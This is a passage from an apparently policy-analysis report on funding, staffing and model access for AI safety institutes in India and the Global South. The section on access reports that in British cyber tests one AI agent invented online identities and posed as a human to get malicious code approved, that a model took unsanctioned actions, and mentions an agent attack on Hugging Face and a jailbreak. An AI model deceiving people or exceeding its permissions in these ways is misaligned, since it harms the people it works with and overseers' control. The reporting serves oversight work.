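Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) breaks down the mission's five-year budget. A crore is ten million.

| Part of the mission | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4,563 | 44.0% |
| Foundation models | 1,971 | 19.0% |
| Start-up finance | 1,943 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 883 | 8.5% |
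| Applications | 689 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 200 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 103 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |

The last line provides about 2.5 million dollars for the institute's projects, or half a million a year. The mission set aside five times that total for overheads and contingency. Brazil plans to give its centre in Minas Gerais roughly nine times the institute's yearly project funding. There is no separate public figure for the institute's running costs.

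India could afford more. The government budgeted 2,000 crore rupees for the whole mission in 2025–26 and later cut its estimate to 800 crore. Computing power is available too, since Financial Express cites a finding that nearly 80% of the mission's chips sit unused. A small team could use some of them to test open-weight models now, but the institute lacks that team and a government decision about what the team should do.

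India's safety research has made more progress. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported eight projects in March, and by July there were 13. Their subjects include bias, privacy, algorithm auditing, deepfake detection and generative AI security, according to Business Standard's *Govt to support 20 indigenous sovereign AI models under IndiaAI Mission*. Even if all the safety money went to these 13 projects, they would receive less than $200,000 each on average.

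There is no public evidence that the institute has tested a foreign frontier model, before or after release. It does not appear to have published an evaluation of an Indian model. Chaudhuri writes that no Indian body, public or private, is dedicated solely to testing the models that reach Indian users.

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, goes further and says India has not produced a single AI safety benchmark. That is too sweeping if social bias counts as a safety problem, because researchers at IIT Bombay published BharatBBQ, a bias test in Indian languages, in 2025. But he is right that India has little to help developers recognise dangerous answers in a language such as Marathi.

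India is also outside the International Network. Kenya joined without a working institute, so India's lack of one doesn't explain its absence. The network grew out of the Seoul summit of May 2024, where India did not endorse the leaders' declaration (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India).

### What the New Delhi summit produced for testing

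India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists four Indian signatories: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures. Both promises are voluntary (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026), and companies can choose their tools and methods (Construction World, *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*).

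Usage data could help testers decide where to start. If many people in Bihar ask a chatbot about medicines in Bhojpuri, for example, testers could start by checking its medical answers in that language. But usage totals can't show whether the answers were right. A company could also keep its promise on languages by writing and marking its own test. Neither promise gives an outside institute access to a model.

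The summit's declaration won the support of 92 countries, including the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign the previous summit's statement in Paris. It discusses "secure and trusted" AI but does not use the word "safety". Singh and colleagues count 15 uses of "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's and 6 in the Paris statement. Word counts are a crude measure, but India gained broad agreement partly by playing down the subject that a safety institute exists to study. One of the summit's working groups did propose an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of tests and tools for the Global South.

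#### A network without governments

On 20 February, five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit. That is the founders' name for it, though the launch session's title used "Global South AI Safety Research Network". The founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre for responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the International Innovation Corps. The Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* describes the network as independent and led by civil society.

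Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued at the launch that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have safety institutes soon. Research groups close to the places where people use AI could fill part of the gap. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists the five projects that she planned for the first year:

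- multilingual benchmarks
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in reporting incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, with work on how AI affects jobs
- tests of AI tools that give health information to clinicians

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a fault such work might catch. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates word for word as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that interpreted the phrase literally could miss an emergency.

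In May the network announced a Global South AI Safety Report on how people build, use and maintain AI systems and what goes wrong, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32*. There is no public sign yet that the five projects have finished any benchmarks, and the network's funding is unclear. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras centre, warned at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once and would need to avoid competing with each other.

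The buying guidelines may be the most useful of the five because they don't depend on a developer's goodwill, but the network can't make any ministry adopt them.

### Lessons from eleven jurisdictions

Before the summit, India's government had some advice from a comparison of institutes in eleven jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and China. The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi launched the comparison in November 2025. The launch was one of the mission's own pre-summit events, according to the centre's *Operationalising AI Safety* (2025).

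The centre concludes that newer institutes should not simply copy older ones. Governments elsewhere have been shifting their focus from safety towards innovation, which may suit them, but bias and low digital literacy remain serious risks in the Global South. Institutes there also have less money, and weak representation in international bodies leaves them with fewer possible partners. The centre recommends that they give people outside government a real say in how they are run, press for more seats in international bodies, and concentrate scarce funds and specialists where they matter most.

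India's hub-and-spoke design partly follows the first recommendation, since the director is supposed to build partnerships with universities, companies and civil society. But partners can carry out projects without having helped to choose them, and a university that depends on the hub's grants has a reason not to criticise the hub. An independent board that published its priorities would be closer to what the centre recommends.

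The recommended half a million dollars a year could pay for some good tests in Indian languages or for a small part of the secure facilities that a developer might demand before sharing an unreleased model, but not both. Language tests are the better place to start, because India can run them on open-weight models.

### Could South Asia share an institute?

No proposal for a South Asian institute appears as developed as those for Latin America and Africa. Pakistan and Nepal approved national AI policies in 2025, and Bangladesh and Sri Lanka have worked on policies or strategies. None of the four seems to have a body that tests frontier models.

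India and its neighbours have good technical reasons to share the work. India shares Bengali with Bangladesh, Tamil with Sri Lanka, Nepali with Nepal, and Urdu with Pakistan. If researchers in Dhaka wrote a good safety test in Bengali, researchers in Kolkata could use it right away.

The politics are much worse. The obvious home for an institute would be the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC), whose eight members decide by unanimity. Its leaders met in 2014. Their next summit, planned for Islamabad in 2016, collapsed when India and several other members withdrew after an attack on an Indian army base. India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025. Neither is likely to let the other's officials handle tests of whether a model can attack a power grid.

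India has worked around Pakistan before, launching a communications satellite for its neighbours at its own expense in 2017 after Pakistan declined to take part. It could similarly offer a testing service, with Bangladesh and Nepal supplying the questions and India running them on its idle chips. But the neighbours would then depend on India for their evidence about AI, much as India now depends on organisations in London and San Francisco. They would have more reason to trust the service if they had seats on its board. The countries could agree on those seats through BIMSTEC, a group that includes India, Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka but not Pakistan.

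#### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Southeast Asia already has a modest regional body. Leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a declaration on the ASEAN AI Safety Network in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). The network is to share knowledge, coordinate research and support national and regional safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. This mandate would let the network organise evaluations but doesn't require it to.

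Malaysia proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network and hosts it. Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reports that the region's digital ministers endorsed the plan in January 2026, with a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council, senior officials from the member states were to form a governing council. ASEAN's leaders left it to ministers to find long-term funding, and no budget figure appears to be public. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), called it the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network, but there is no public evidence that it has tested a model.

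ASEAN has two advantages over South Asia. The first is Singapore, whose institute ran the International Network's ten-language exercise and could train testers from Vietnam or Indonesia. India is the natural candidate for this role in South Asia, but while it has the chips and engineers, it does not yet have a comparable institute. The second is that ASEAN governments keep meeting even when they are fighting. Thailand and Cambodia exchanged fire across their border in July 2025, and three months later both took part in the summit that created ASEAN's AI safety network. South Asia's leaders have not kept SAARC meeting through their own conflicts.

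MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* says the network is expected to work with ASEAN's dialogue partners, the outside powers, including India, with which it holds regular talks. Joint tests in Tamil, also an official language of Singapore, would be an easy first project and would not need Pakistan's consent.

### Can India lead with light rules and its own models?

Indian officials want their country to speak for the Global South. Shrivastava said in October that the United States and China should not settle the rules of AI safety without India and other countries. Chaudhuri agrees that India should help write the rules, but warns that it will have little influence without evidence.

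Some campaigners also see AI testing as a business opportunity. Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, co-founders of a Paris-based AI safety group, argue in Business Standard's *AI safety frameworks must keep pace with rapid advances in LLM tools* that India could do for AI testing what it did for generic drugs. The comparison leaves out that the drug trade works because Indian manufacturers can buy and study the original medicine, and foreign regulators require proof that the copy is as good. AI testers can't count on access to a closed model before release, and few governments require anyone to buy their results.

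India's effort to build its own models creates a conflict of interest for its safety institute, but could also help it. The government has chosen 20 model proposals to support, and the mission has budgeted 96 times as much for foundation models as for safety. If the institute found that one of these models gave dangerous medical advice in Hindi, the finding would embarrass the programme that pays the institute's staff. But domestic developers could give the institute the complete access that foreign companies may refuse, and its staff could gain testing experience on these models. Without a new law, the mission could make testing a condition of receiving subsidised chips.

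India's preference for light regulation has a longer history. When officials were discussing an institute in 2024, people in industry feared it would become another regulator, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The government's guidelines of November 2025 put principles first, and Mint's *AI governance* (2026) reports that the government has since set up one committee to coordinate ministries and another to give expert advice. But India uses binding rules when it considers a harm urgent, and it already requires watermarks on AI-generated content and the removal of harmful synthetic media.

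That attitude may be changing for frontier AI too. Shrivastava cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a reason for proper regulation. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) reported on 4 October that the government was considering new rules. Four days later, the electronics minister promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that by 6 December the ministry had delayed the paper, citing those developments.

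India's large market gives it more power than its institute does. If India's public hospitals bought only models that had passed a published test in their patients' languages, developers would have a commercial reason to fix models that failed. Other countries could use the method, though a Kenyan hospital would learn little about a model's Kiswahili from a pass in Hindi. To lead the Global South in testing, India would have to share its tools and its spare chips with countries that need their own tests.

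## Can poorer countries pay for and staff an institute?

India's safety institute has about half a million dollars a year for projects, which Britain's spends in roughly two days. Supporters of new institutes reply that Britain is unusual, that the average institute costs 10 million dollars a year, and that testing a model is far cheaper than building one.

### What existing institutes spend

The 10 million figure dates from 2024. AIEONME takes it from a review that year by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that most members of the International Network spent around that amount. Galdon Clavell and Magaard repeated it in July 2026 as though it were current.

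| Institute | Yearly budget | In US dollars | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66 million, before an increase in October 2026 | About 85 million | More than 100 technical staff, about 250 in all |
| United States | $10 million | 10 million | Not given |
| Singapore | S$10 million | About 7.7 million | Not given |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | About 7.3 million a year | Not given |
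| Japan | Not given | Not given | About 23 |

The British budget and technical headcount come from the AI Security Institute itself. The American budget appears in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which members of Congress sent to their colleagues in charge of spending. The other figures are less certain because they come second-hand from AIEONME.

The four known budgets average 27.5 million dollars, but three of them are 10 million or less, so 10 million is a fair guide to what a small institute spends, though not to the cost of the kind of testing Britain does. The British and American budgets also exclude substantial support from elsewhere in government. Britain's institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The American centre belongs to NIST, which received 55 million dollars for AI work in the same year, including the centre's 10 million.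 A new institute in Nairobi or La Paz would have no parent organisation with comparable resources.

Budgets in the richest countries are also starting to rise. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for Britain's institute. If the government spread the money over three years, for example, it would add £40 million a year and bring the institute's yearly budget to £106 million.

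The American centre has received 10 million dollars in each of the last three financial years. The White House has requested 27 million for 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). A bill in Congress would originally have given the centre 20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought it needed closer to 100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. By late November the bill provided for 100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Republicans hope to pass it before the new Congress meets in January.

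### Is testing as cheap as it looks?

AIEONME argues that evaluation needs 100 to 10,000 times less computing power than training. It measures both in GPU-hours, each equal to one advanced chip running for one hour. Meta used about 30.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024. METR's tests of how well a model can do AI research use up to eight H100s for eight hours, or 64 GPU-hours.

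30,800,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 481,000

On this count, one test takes almost 500,000 times less computing than training. But judging a model takes more than one test. Testers set many different tasks, repeat each one because a model may succeed only sometimes, and start again when the developer changes the model's safeguards. Some tests are also much longer. One run of MLE-Bench, OpenAI's set of machine-learning contests, takes about 1,800 GPU-hours on slower chips. Suppose an institute needs a thousand runs of 300 GPU-hours each.

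1,000 × 300 = 300,000 GPU-hours

30,800,000 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 103

Testing is now about a hundred times cheaper than training, which is the bottom of AIEONME's range. At an assumed price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour, the training would cost 92 million dollars and the tests 900,000 dollars. Time could be a bigger problem than money. AIEONME proposes a cluster of 128 to 256 chips. The thousand runs would keep 128 chips busy for 98 days, but testers usually have a few weeks before a release.

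The 64 GPU-hours also exclude the computing needed to run the model being tested. In METR's tests, the AI agent uses the eight chips to run experiments, but the agent itself runs on other chips. If it is a closed model, those chips belong to the developer, which charges for their use unless it agrees to waive the fee. If it is an open-weight model, the institute has to supply them.

Suppose one attempt at a long hacking task costs 100 dollars in fees. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost 100,000 dollars per model, so testing ten models a year would cost a million dollars. As models become able to work for longer without help, testers need longer tasks to find their limits. Tasks ten times as long could raise the yearly fees to 10 million dollars, more than a small institute spends on salaries.

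Falling prices offset some of this. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (November 2025) that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks came from using more expensive models, but that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of five to ten a year. An institute that waits a year can therefore test the same level of ability for a fraction of the price. Waiting makes sense for a test of medical Kiswahili on a model that hospitals will use for years, but not for a warning about a new model's ability to attack banks.

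Cheaper chips do not lower an institute's other costs. To test whether a model helps novices more than a search engine does, an institute has to recruit and pay two groups of people, one using the model and one using a search engine. It also needs biologists and security specialists to judge the results, and rooms and networks secure enough for dangerous tests.

### A budget for thirty people

Thirty people is a realistic size for a first team. Britain's institute had just over 30 technical researchers in mid-2024, according to Kore and Dhawan. AIEONME wants to open the Latin American institute with about 30 staff, 60% of them highly trained technical specialists.

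The two budgets below therefore assume 18 technical staff and 12 others. Britain's institute has advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000. Technical salaries are at about the bottom of that range in the lower budget and about the top in the higher one.

| Item | Lower budget (millions of dollars) | Higher budget (millions of dollars) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2.6 | 5.0 | Technical staff at $85,000 or $187,000, others at $40,000, plus 30% for pensions and payroll taxes |
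| Computing power | 0.9 | 1.8 | 300,000 or 600,000 GPU-hours at $3 |
| Fees for closed models | 1.0 | 3.0 | Ten models at $100,000 or $300,000 each |
| Human comparison groups and outside experts | 0.5 | 1.5 | Two or six studies at $250,000 each |
| Secure rooms, offices and cyber security | 1.0 | 2.0 | Rough estimate |
| Travel, training and legal advice | 0.5 | 0.5 | Rough estimate |
| Reserve | 1.3 | 2.8 | 20% of the above |
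| Total | 7.8 | 16.6 | |

Most of these prices are guesses, but the totals are close to what governments pay. Britain's institute costs about 340,000 dollars per employee, so 30 people would cost 10.2 million. The White House wants to add 16 million dollars and 34 posts to the American programme, or about 470,000 dollars per post. At that rate, 30 people would cost 14.2 million. AIEONME's estimate for its institute's first two years is higher, partly because the staff would grow to more than 50.

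Staff pay makes up only about a third of either total, so low local wages save a limited amount. An institute in Dhaka pays the same dollar prices for chips and model fees as one in London. If the local currency loses half its value against the dollar, those costs double in local currency.

Several governments could afford the lower budget. It is about 3% of what India planned to spend each year on its AI mission. Galdon Clavell and Magaard calculate that less than 0.5% of Brazil's $4.25 billion AI plan goes to oversight and governance, which is at most $21 million over the whole plan, or about $4 million a year. In 2025 African governments announced a $60 billion fund for AI infrastructure, talent and companies. If the fund actually receives that money, a thousandth of it would cover the smaller institute's budget for more than seven years.

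### Who would work there?

Even the United States struggles to hire testers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the people the American centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has filled in since, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

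An institute in a poorer country would have to compete for staff with foreign institutes as well as companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised research posts at more than 300,000 dollars a year, excluding shares. Britain's institute pays less, but its salaries would still be very attractive to an engineer on a government salary in Nairobi or Buenos Aires. The 85,000-dollar salary in the lower budget might keep some people at home, but it might also be more than a minister earns, which a finance ministry could find hard to accept.

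Emigration is already a problem in Latin America. AIEONME cites a 2025 regional index that found only two countries, Costa Rica and Uruguay, gain more AI talent than they lose. Brazil, Mexico, Chile, Argentina and Colombia produce 90% of the region's AI research, and all five are losing talent. AIEONME overstates the problem by saying that researchers from the region test frontier models only from abroad, since the team at Goiás that built MiJaBench works in Brazil. But the index covers AI talent in general, and only a small share of those people know how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

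Published audits give a rough idea of where evaluators work. In Argentina, a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires audited a system for predicting teenage pregnancies, which it reconstructed from the published method. GobLab, a Chilean university group, has assessed more than a dozen government systems since 2021. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found three academic audits in India, all of commercial face or speech recognition software, and no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. These counts may understate what each region could do, because many capable people may never have published an audit.

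Britain, by comparison, had 524 companies selling AI assurance in 2024, with more than 12,500 employees. Because assurance includes paperwork and management checks, few of these employees could test a frontier model. In a survey of people who said they worked in algorithmic auditing, only 37% had ever taken part in an audit.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the Global South lacks funding rather than ability, because people learn to audit when somebody pays for audits. This is plausible for government systems, since a good statistician can learn to check a welfare scoring system, and local knowledge gives her an advantage over a foreign consultant. It is less convincing for frontier testing, where the same few specialists can choose between employers on several continents. A new institute's funding may only move them from one employer to another.

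Slow hiring makes the shortage worse. In 2026, when Britain's government broke up the department that housed its institute, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months. Computer Weekly quotes him comparing that delay to three generations of frontier models. A new institute that took a year to approve job descriptions would fall just as far behind before running its first test.

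### Doing more with a small team

Britain's free testing software, Inspect, comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations and would save a new institute months of programming. The institute would still need money for model fees and experts who can judge whether a laboratory protocol is dangerous. Public tests also lose value because developers may train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Kore and Dhawan cite Ada Lovelace Institute researchers, who warn that this makes benchmarks easy to manipulate. A new institute would need its own private questions, which it could write in languages that existing tests cover poorly.

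Pooling works best for costs that don't grow with each extra member, such as secure rooms and software. Four countries that shared the lower budget equally would pay less than 2 million dollars each. They would still need people at home who can use the results, though not all of them have to be testers. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes a frontier AI course that two people at Britain's institute developed and that has reached more than 400 civil servants. A procurement officer who has taken such a course can ask a vendor for the right test results.

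Secondments could train new testers but also give those testers a chance to leave. A Kenyan engineer who spends a year at Britain's institute will learn methods no textbook covers, and may get a job offer in London. A guaranteed post at home with a raise would give her a reason to return. Kore and Dhawan also mention joint appointments with universities and sabbaticals from industry. Joint appointments suit poorer countries because a professor can keep a secure job and test models two days a week. Sabbaticals bring in rarer skills, but someone who plans to return to OpenAI should not be judging its models.

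A country can save the most money by specialising. Suppose it hires six technical staff and four others, at the lower rates of pay, to test open-weight models in its own languages. Salaries would cost about 870,000 dollars a year, 50,000 GPU-hours about 150,000 dollars, and offices and language experts perhaps 300,000 dollars. With a 20% reserve, the total is about 1.6 million dollars a year. Such a team could find a dangerous mistake in a medical translation or show that a safeguard fails in Bengali, but it could not test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

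### What else could the money buy?

The World Health Organization estimates that governments in low-income countries spend around 10 dollars per person a year on health. The lower budget would cover that spending for almost 800,000 people. Supporters of an institute can't show that it would save as many lives as spending the money on health, so a health minister in a very poor country would be right to object. Such a country doesn't need to test frontier models itself, and it could join a pooled body later if one proved useful.

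The objection is weaker in India or Brazil, because their governments have already decided to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI. An institute there would mainly compete for money with additional chips. Moving 3% of an AI budget from computing to testing wouldn't take money from clinics, and it may prevent the government from buying a system that doesn't work.

Institutes face a harder choice between testing frontier models and checking the ordinary systems that governments already use. In Buenos Aires, the police were allowed to use facial recognition only to search for people on a list of fugitives. Two civil society groups challenged the system in court, and court-ordered technical examinations found that it had also been used to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. This finding required access to the system's records but did not require a frontier laboratory.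 A court declared the system unconstitutional in 2022.

Small reviews can also catch problems before a system does harm. Between 2022 and 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, carried out 13 light assessments in Africa and Asia with the German development agency GIZ. The team advised the developers of a Ugandan tool for estimating coffee yields to include more women in its training data and remove farmers' names before publishing records. It also found that a platform giving farming advice in Kenya and India had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to take control of the model.

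Such fixes cost little while a system is new. A government that can afford only one small team would do better to start with these reviews than with frontier tests, because nobody abroad is likely to do the reviews for free. Development banks could pay for many of them. If a bank lent 50 million dollars for a digital benefits system and reserved 1% for an independent audit, the auditors would have half a million dollars. Eticas would gain business from such a rule, but it would be a good rule even if other auditors got the work.

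### Who pays, and what might they want in return?

Donors can help auditors get access they couldn't get alone, as the child-welfare audit in Latin America showed, but they also shape the work. Eticas writes that funding conditions sometimes prevented it from using a consistent method, and that it adapted the 13 assessments to what GIZ's programmes needed. Even a donor that never asks for a favourable result influences the findings by choosing which systems auditors examine and how closely.

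A donor agreement can limit that influence by letting the institute choose its own tests, requiring publication by a fixed date, and guaranteeing funding for several years so that the donor can't withdraw it over an unwelcome report. If a donor refused these terms, the institute would have reason to suspect that the donor wanted influence over its work.

Money from AI companies creates a more direct conflict of interest, yet even Britain accepts some help from them. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats rather than grade the companies' models, so the conflict is smaller than it would be at a safety institute. But a lab that relies on free models may find it hard to criticise the companies that supply them.

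A safety institute can more easily defend accepting free use of a model from the company it is testing than accepting a grant for salaries. Model fees are about an eighth of the lower budget, so the institute could survive if a company withdrew its credits after a bad result, but not if it lost the funding for its payroll. Governments could also charge companies for testing without letting them choose the tester. For example, a health ministry that buys a diagnostic system could add the cost of testing to the contract and pay the institute directly.

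Public funding can also expose an institute to political pressure. In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that the American centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften or hide findings to please the industry, while others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money. The centre had already stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. A law requiring a new institute to publish its results, whoever pays for the tests, could better protect it from such pressure.

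## Can an institute test models whose owners may refuse access?

Even an institute with money, staff and a legal duty to publish can't test a closed model on its own initiative, because the developer decides who may use the model, which version they get and when to switch it off. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) contrasts this with strong encryption in the 1990s, which spread around the world despite American export controls because the software was freely available.

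### What each level of access can show

Suppose Kenya's planned institute wants to know whether a new model could help thieves empty mobile-money accounts. With an ordinary paid account, its testers can ask the model for scam messages in Kiswahili. If the model writes them, the testers have found a fault they can report. If it refuses, they can't tell whether it lacks the skill or its safeguards are blocking it. To find out, they need a version with the safeguards switched off. To warn people before thieves can buy the model, they need that version before release.

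| Access | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paid public use | How does the released product treat ordinary users, including in local languages? | What the model can do behind its safeguards |
| Restricted release to chosen partners | Which flaws can the model find in a partner's own systems? | How it would behave in the hands of the public |
| Pre-release testing with model safeguards on | Will the product resist misuse on the day it goes on sale? | How much harm somebody could do by getting round the safeguards |
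| Testing with model safeguards off | How much could a determined attacker get out of the model? | How well the public version's safeguards will hold |
| Downloaded weights | What can the model do, even after further training? | How well the developer's own filters and account checks work |

An institute that relies on a paid account could also lose access, because safety tests closely resemble attacks and a company may close an account that appears to be attacking its model.

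Britain's institute has had most of these kinds of access. The cyber tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions also covered Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get somebody to approve malicious code it had written. The institute had disabled some of the safeguards on both companies' models, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. Britain's AI minister said the public cannot get the versions the institute tested, The Indian Express reports. A tester with a paid account would have been much less likely to see this behaviour.

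*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need deeper access as models become more sophisticated, or they will miss security problems.

### Access by consent

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament in a written answer that Britain's AI institute had tested more than 30 models in "voluntary collaboration" with developers (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The American centre works the same way. Whittaker (2025), in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's work with both bodies as voluntary.

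The American government, however, has more leverage when it requests access. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that lets US agencies preview the most powerful models before any other "trusted partner" sees them. A classified threshold determines which models count. The preview is officially voluntary, but RUSI puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the same government can restrict a company's exports.

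Britain's institute can offer developers only its usefulness. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that developers respect the institute and that this "is why it has early access". That was probably true, but respect did not secure early access for long. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to the institute first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. OpenAI, by contrast, had let it test GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, and the institute wrote in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

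Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two more models. These were the models the White House asked the companies to keep from Britain's institute until US agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report in which an American official gave the reason as "they're American companies" and added that the policy covered every new frontier model. Narayan helped reverse the policy in October, but when Bloomberg asked whether the new arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

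Britain therefore needs both the developer's agreement and the US government's tolerance. A new institute in Nairobi or São Paulo would need the same, and it would start without Britain's record of finding faults that developers wanted to fix. Its best offer would be tests that nobody else can run well, such as checking whether model safeguards work in Kiswahili.

### Who got access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company kept it from the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations, mostly American, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Britain's institute also tested the model. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding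 in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

In early June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful 'Mythos' AI*, relying on the Financial Times, names 14 of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only one of the 14 in the Global South.

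Project Glasswing is good evidence that a company can decide which countries get to repair their systems first. By June, early participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A power company in Lagos that was not in the programme had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in its software. Some countries outside the programme do benefit indirectly. Swift, which carries payment messages between banks worldwide, is a member, so a bank in Nairobi is safer when Swift repairs a flaw. But the project is weak evidence about safety institutes, because most of the new members run infrastructure such as banking, energy and telecoms networks, and they use the model to check software, not to judge whether the model is safe.

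#### The American order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its newest model with extra restrictions, for general use. Selected customers got Mythos 5, the less restricted version. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government was worried about a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the jailbreak involved asking the model to read a codebase and point out its flaws, which Anthropic said rival models could also do.

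Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph it had "zero chance" of getting one. Commerce lifted the order at the end of June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Financial Express' *Is Claude Fable 5 still inaccessible in India despite US clearance?* (2026) reports that, in return, the company promised designated US government partners pre-release access to its frontier models and computing power for joint safety research.

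No one has publicly confirmed whether foreign safety institutes also lost access. The wording covered their staff, and no public account mentions an exception for government testers. A minister told the Lords on 16 June that Britain's institute had tested both models before launch and that they were now unavailable worldwide, but did not say whether the institute still had its own copy to test. The institute most likely lost access for almost three weeks. It would have kept its existing results, which is a practical argument for testing early.

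The order also exposes a weakness in secondments. It would have barred a Brazilian engineer on loan to the American centre, because it applied to foreign nationals inside the United States.

According to an opinion article in Mint, the order treated a bank in Mumbai, a hospital in Nairobi and a university in Berlin alike. It therefore shows a dependence shared by all countries outside the United States, rather than discrimination against poorer ones. The order was also narrower than some of the reaction suggested. Anthropic's other models kept working, according to the company's statement in Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, so the order did not affect the Mythos Preview that Project Glasswing's members had. Export lawyers doubted that Commerce could lawfully treat remote use of a model as an export. If a court agreed, the next such order might fail, but a foreign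 institute could hardly plan its work around a lawsuit between Anthropic and the American government.

#### Congo's wait for Claude

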